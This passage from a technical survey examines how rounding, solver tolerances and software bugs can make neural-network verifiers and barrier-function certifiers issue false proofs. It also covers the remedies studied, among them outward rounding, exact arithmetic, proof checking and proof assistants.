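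Barrier networks rarely contain very large numbers. When a program adds up n products in double precision, the rounding error is at most about n × 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ times the sum of their absolute values. For 64 products whose absolute values add up to 100, that is less than 10⁻¹². Later layers can magnify the error, but rounding is mainly a risk for conditions that hold with almost no margin and for networks with extreme weights.

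*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes an earlier certifier that computed a Lipschitz bound of 0 for a non-constant network with weights of about ±1.18 × 10⁻³⁸. The square of such a weight rounds to zero in single precision, so a norm computed from squares is also zero. In a grid check, a Lipschitz bound of 0 would make any spacing seem fine enough. A later layer could restore the output to an ordinary size by multiplying it by 10³⁸, but the product of the norms would still be zero.

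Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, deliberately searched for failures. They studied image classifiers, where the verifier must prove that no small change to an image changes its label. Their verifier, MIPVerify, uses the mixed-integer solver Gurobi. They darkened each image until MIPVerify could only just prove the property, found the altered image closest to changing label, and added tiny random perturbations. They tested 32 images from each of two data sets with five ways of running the network, and in 82 of the 320 cases they found an image whose label changed despite the proof. One fast but less accurate method of computing convolutions accounted for 32 of the 82.

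These cases show that the guarantee did not hold for the network as run. MIPVerify may still have been right about the network in exact arithmetic, because the running network's own rounding could also have caused the failures.

CROWN's looser bounds gave it some protection. It verified 29 of the 32 original images from one data set but none of the darkened versions, so it gave no false results for them. But Jia and Rinard also designed a network for which CROWN gave a false result. The network contains a unit whose largest possible input is exactly zero, so a small rounding error can activate that unit.

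In 2021 Zombori and others attacked a verifier with a network designed to cause numerical errors in its mixed-integer solver. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity ran several verifiers on that network in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025). MIPVerify and two other verifiers that use optimisation missed the behaviour planted in the network, while those that use only bound propagation detected it.

### Solver tolerances

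The mixed-integer encoding of a ReLU unit includes the constraint z ≤ Us, where z is the unit's output, U is an upper bound on its input, and s is the on/off variable. Solvers accept a value of s that is only close to 0 or 1. Suppose the tolerance is 10⁻⁵ and the input ranges from −10⁴ to 10⁴. The solver then accepts s = 10⁻⁵ as 0, and the constraint allows

z ≤ 10⁴ × 10⁻⁵ = 0.1.

A unit with input −1 should output 0, but in the program it may output 0.1. If the next layer multiplies this by −20, the computed value of h falls by 2.

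This error causes false alarms. The correct solution, s = 0 and z = 0, still satisfies every constraint, so the extra freedom can only lower the minimum the solver looks for. Tighter bounds on the unit's input reduce the error. With U = 10, the unit could output at most 0.0001.

False proofs can come from the rule that tells a solver when to stop. Linear programming solvers usually ignore an improvement if its rate is below a tolerance. Suppose the Lie derivative on some piece is

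0.005 − 10⁻⁶t, for t between 0 and 10⁴.

Its true minimum is −0.005, but a solver that treats slopes of up to 10⁻⁶ as zero may stop at t = 0 and report 0.005. A verifier that uses this value accepts a false candidate. The same happens if a mixed-integer solver stops early and the verifier uses the best value found instead of the proven lower bound.

Rounding in the linear programs that find the boundary pieces can also make a very thin piece look empty, and the verifier then never checks the Lie derivative there.

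Tolerances also cause false proofs when the solver must find a suitable control input, because they loosen the constraints and let an unsuitable input pass. Safety filters, which choose inputs while the system runs, face this problem constantly. *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2026) warns that a computed value can satisfy the barrier inequality when the exact value does not, especially near an actuator's limits. Its algorithms compute an input in ordinary floating point but accept it only after a separate check establishes that it satisfies the inequality and the actuator limits.

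Tsao and Talbot (2026) present evidence in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* that Gurobi's answers are inexact. Three coordinates of Gurobi's solution to a system of six trigonometric equations fell outside the ranges computed by IBEX, a solver that uses interval arithmetic with safe rounding. The largest discrepancy was only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, so it would matter only for a condition with practically no margin.

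### Programming errors

A tester looking for bugs that produce false proofs needs problems on which any proof must be wrong. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) made such problems for *SoundnessBench* by planting counterexamples. They trained 26 classifiers to label inputs correctly almost everywhere in a small region but incorrectly at a chosen point. They kept the 206 points that strong search methods failed to find. Any proof that a classifier labels every input correctly in a region containing one of its planted points is false.

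They tested α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT and two versions of Marabou. Three of the verifiers returned false proofs:

| Verifier | Networks affected | False proofs |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on units | Two with average pooling | 10 of 10 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on inputs | The same two | 7 of 10 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on units | The same two | 10 of 10 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on inputs | The same two | 4 of 10 |
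| Marabou, 2023 version | One with tanh units and two transformers | 29 of 30 |

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT shared a bug because both use a library called auto_LiRPA to compute bounds. An average-pooling layer slides a window across an image, and the library assumed that the window always moves by its own width. The developers fixed the error after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases, and both verifiers adopted the fix. Marabou's developers suspect a problem in its interaction with Gurobi, but the cause remains unknown. The 2024 version of Marabou gave no false proofs on the tanh network and does not support transformers.

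No verifier returned a false proof on the fully connected networks, the kind that barrier papers normally use. This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited because those networks contained only 31 of the planted counterexamples, and a verifier that timed out after 100 seconds also counted as making no false claim.

Tsao and Talbot found further errors when they tested verifiers on nine small problems from a 2025 verifier competition. They switched off the preliminary search for counterexamples, so the verifiers had to rely on their main algorithms. α,β-CROWN returned "unsat" for two problems that have counterexamples, and so did PyRAT when it ran on a graphics processor. Tsao and Talbot attribute the errors to rounding, but the test does not isolate the cause. With safe rounding on an ordinary processor, PyRAT timed out on both problems, so we cannot tell whether it would have answered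 correctly.

### The exact network and the one that runs

A correct proof about a network in exact arithmetic may not hold when the network runs with rounding. Szász and colleagues demonstrated this with classifiers that detect how the computer adds numbers. One contains a unit that computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which equals 1 in double precision and 0 in single precision. Depending on the result, the classifier either behaves normally or gives wrong labels, and its accuracy was 98.11% in one precision and 0.11% in the other.

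Another classifier's output depends on the order in which numbers are added. On a graphics processor, with the same software, its accuracy was 0.11% when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% when it processed ten at once.

Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers in ten configurations. None detected the switch that depends on precision or the hardest of the three that depend on order, although no environment they tried triggered that order-dependent switch. Most of these verifiers may have been right about the exact network, where the hidden behaviour never occurs. The single-precision version of β-CROWN seems to be an exception, because the classifier used against it misbehaves when the switch equals 1, which is also the switch's exact value. If the classifier follows the printed design, the exact network misbehaves too and β-CROWN's proof is false.

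*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) points out that a network run in floating point is not a Lipschitz function, because rounding makes its output move in small jumps. The covering argument in Lipschitz-based methods therefore applies to the network in exact arithmetic, and a claim about the floating-point network needs an additional error bound.

### What carries over to barrier functions

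The tests above use general network verifiers, mostly on classifiers, and no comparable benchmark appears to exist for barrier functions. Barrier verifiers have the same problems with rounding errors and solver tolerances, because they use the same arithmetic and often the same kinds of solver. The tests are less informative about bugs, because a classifier test exercises the code that bounds a network's output but not the code that bounds its gradient or multiplies that gradient by the dynamics. Such a test might catch the unsafe lines for tanh in the preprint by Vertovec and colleagues, if the code uses them, but not the faulty rule for multiplying derivatives in LightCROWN.

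The difference between the exact network and the running one is often less serious for a barrier function. If an engineer uses h only to prove that a fixed controller is safe, h never has to run on the machine, but the controller does, so its rounding error matters. If the error in a single control input is at most e, the Lie derivative changes by at most |∇h(x)·g(x)|e. If |∇h(x)·g(x)| is at most 10 and e = 10⁻⁶, a margin of 10⁻⁵ in the Lie derivative is enough.

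A safety filter that evaluates h while the system runs needs more care, particularly if h is a ReLU network. Near a kink, a tiny rounding error can activate the wrong unit and give the gradient of the neighbouring piece, which differs from the correct gradient by the full jump between the two pieces. One safe approach is to choose a control input that satisfies the inequality for every piece that rounding could select.

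Planted behaviour is unlikely in a network that engineers train for their own system, but alternating between training and verification creates a milder version of the problem. As with repeated calibration on samples, each extra round gives a false candidate another chance to pass, in this case by triggering an error in the verifier.

A benchmark for barrier verifiers would be easy to build. The system with ẋ = 1 from the discussion of grid checks has no barrier function, so any verifier that accepts a candidate for it is faulty, and testers would not need to hide a counterexample in the network. The most useful candidates would fail only at a kink, on a second boundary or by a very small amount.

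### Safe rounding, exact arithmetic and margins

Outward rounding, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, prevents rounding errors from causing false proofs. In the sum −1 − 2²⁴ + 2²⁴, rounding down gives −2²⁴ − 2 after the first step and −2 at the end. This is a valid lower bound on the true value, −1.

Safe rounding can make a verifier much slower. In Tsao and Talbot's test, PyRAT with safe rounding solved only one of the nine problems within five minutes, partly because switching the processor's rounding mode takes time. Their own solver, JET, also uses safe rounding on graphics processors. It gave no wrong answers, but it solved only two problems, both by finding a counterexample, and completed no proofs.

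dReal gets its interval arithmetic from IBEX, so it rounds outwards. This protects the checks that Peruffo and colleagues, Fossil and Ren and colleagues make with dReal, though not the linear programs that Ren and colleagues use to list the pieces. The barrier tools based on bound propagation do not appear to use outward rounding. Many such tools run on PyTorch, a machine-learning library that does not let a program control the rounding direction. A second check with dReal, like the one that confirmed two of the networks of Vertovec and colleagues, guards against both rounding errors and bugs in the first verifier.

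Exact rational arithmetic eliminates rounding. Both Fossil and Peruffo et al. rely on it when they use Z3. The verified certifier from 2025 also uses exact fractions, which avoids the false Lipschitz bound of 0. But the fractions can grow very long, and computing the norms of large weight matrices this way is prohibitively slow. Jia and Rinard point out that an exact mixed-integer solver would not be enough, because the program that computes each unit's bounds would also have to be exact.

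A remedy that takes less computation is to require a margin larger than the total error. If the computed lower bound is at least 10⁻⁶ and the error is provably below 10⁻⁹, the condition holds. But the error bound needs a proof. Jia and Rinard warn against choosing a margin that only looks large enough, since a network's weights can magnify a rounding error by any factor.

*Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026), an overview of verified numerical software, describes tools that could supply such bounds. Gappa, FPTaylor and PRECiSA calculate how far rounding can move a program's result and produce proofs that another program can check.

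*Formally Proving Invariant Systemic Properties of Control Programs Using Ghost Code* (2025) applies this idea to control programs whose state must stay inside an ellipsoid. Such a set is closely related to those defined by barrier functions and can be written as h = 1 − xᵀPx ≥ 0. The method first proves in exact arithmetic that the state stays inside the ellipsoid. It then bounds the rounding error in each variable and proves that the rounded state also stays inside. The exact result must therefore lie far enough inside the ellipsoid to leave room for the error.

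### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can also record why it found no counterexample, so that a much simpler program can check its reasoning. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) added this feature to Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*. Marabou splits the problem according to which ReLU units are active until the linear constraints within each case contradict each other. For each case, the record contains weights that combine the equations into one that no state can satisfy, as in Farkas' lemma.

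For example, suppose the combined equation is y − 2x = 0, with x between 2 and 3 and y between 0 and 1. The left side is at most 1 − 4 = −3, so it cannot be zero. The checker only has to combine the equations and compare the result with the bounds, without any search.

Isac and colleagues tested the method on networks for aircraft collision avoidance, where Marabou returned "unsat" for 113 queries. Recording the proofs added an average of 5.7% to the running time. The proofs covered 1.46 million cases, of which 77 failed the check. The solver cvc5 then showed that all 77 contained a contradiction, so Marabou's conclusions were right although its proofs of those cases were faulty. This is evidence that numerical errors rarely change the result on ordinary networks, but the proofs did not cover preprocessing, and the researchers turned off some of Marabou's features.

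Their checker was an ordinary C++ program, which could contain errors. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, wrote a new one in Imandra, a system for both running programs and proving theorems about them. It uses exact arithmetic, and they proved that whenever it accepts a record, the query has no solution. It accepted all 456 records they tested. On average, Marabou took about 5.5 seconds to solve a query, and the new checker took about 25 seconds to check the record, compared with at most 0.03 seconds for the C++ checker.

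These records could cover the sign conditions on h when the initial and unsafe sets are polyhedra, and the whole discrete-time check when the dynamics are piecewise linear. They do not cover networks with tanh units, and nonlinear dynamics would require a separate proof that the linear bounds enclose them. None of the neural barrier tools discussed earlier appears to produce such records.

### Barrier functions in proof assistants

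A proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, can also catch a mistake in the theorem that connects the inequalities to safety. *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean* (2026) presents a library for the proof assistant Lean that pairs each type of certificate with a theorem stating exactly when it implies stability or invariance. Proving these theorems in Lean could expose a missing assumption, such as the nonzero gradient. *LLM2Cert* (2026) uses a language model to propose certificates, and solvers and Lean to check them.

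For continuous systems, KeYmaera X is the most established option. The invariant generator Pegasus passes its candidate invariants to KeYmaera X for proof. These invariants are ordinary formulas, such as polynomial inequalities. Proving the same facts about a trained network with hundreds of units would be much harder.

*Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a neural drug-delivery system, describes a method called VerSAILLE that avoids this difficulty. An engineer first uses KeYmaera X to prove that a set of permitted control actions keeps the system safe for all time. A network verifier then only has to show that the neural controller always chooses a permitted action. Because the network doesn't serve as the barrier function, the proof doesn't require a bound on its gradient.

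The final step, from network verifier to proof assistant, still depends on trusting the verifier. Vehicle, a tool that connects the two, passes the verifier's results to the proof assistant as axioms, without proofs that the assistant could check. If the verifier wrongly reports that a property holds, the proof assistant will accept that result and use valid steps to derive a false safety theorem.
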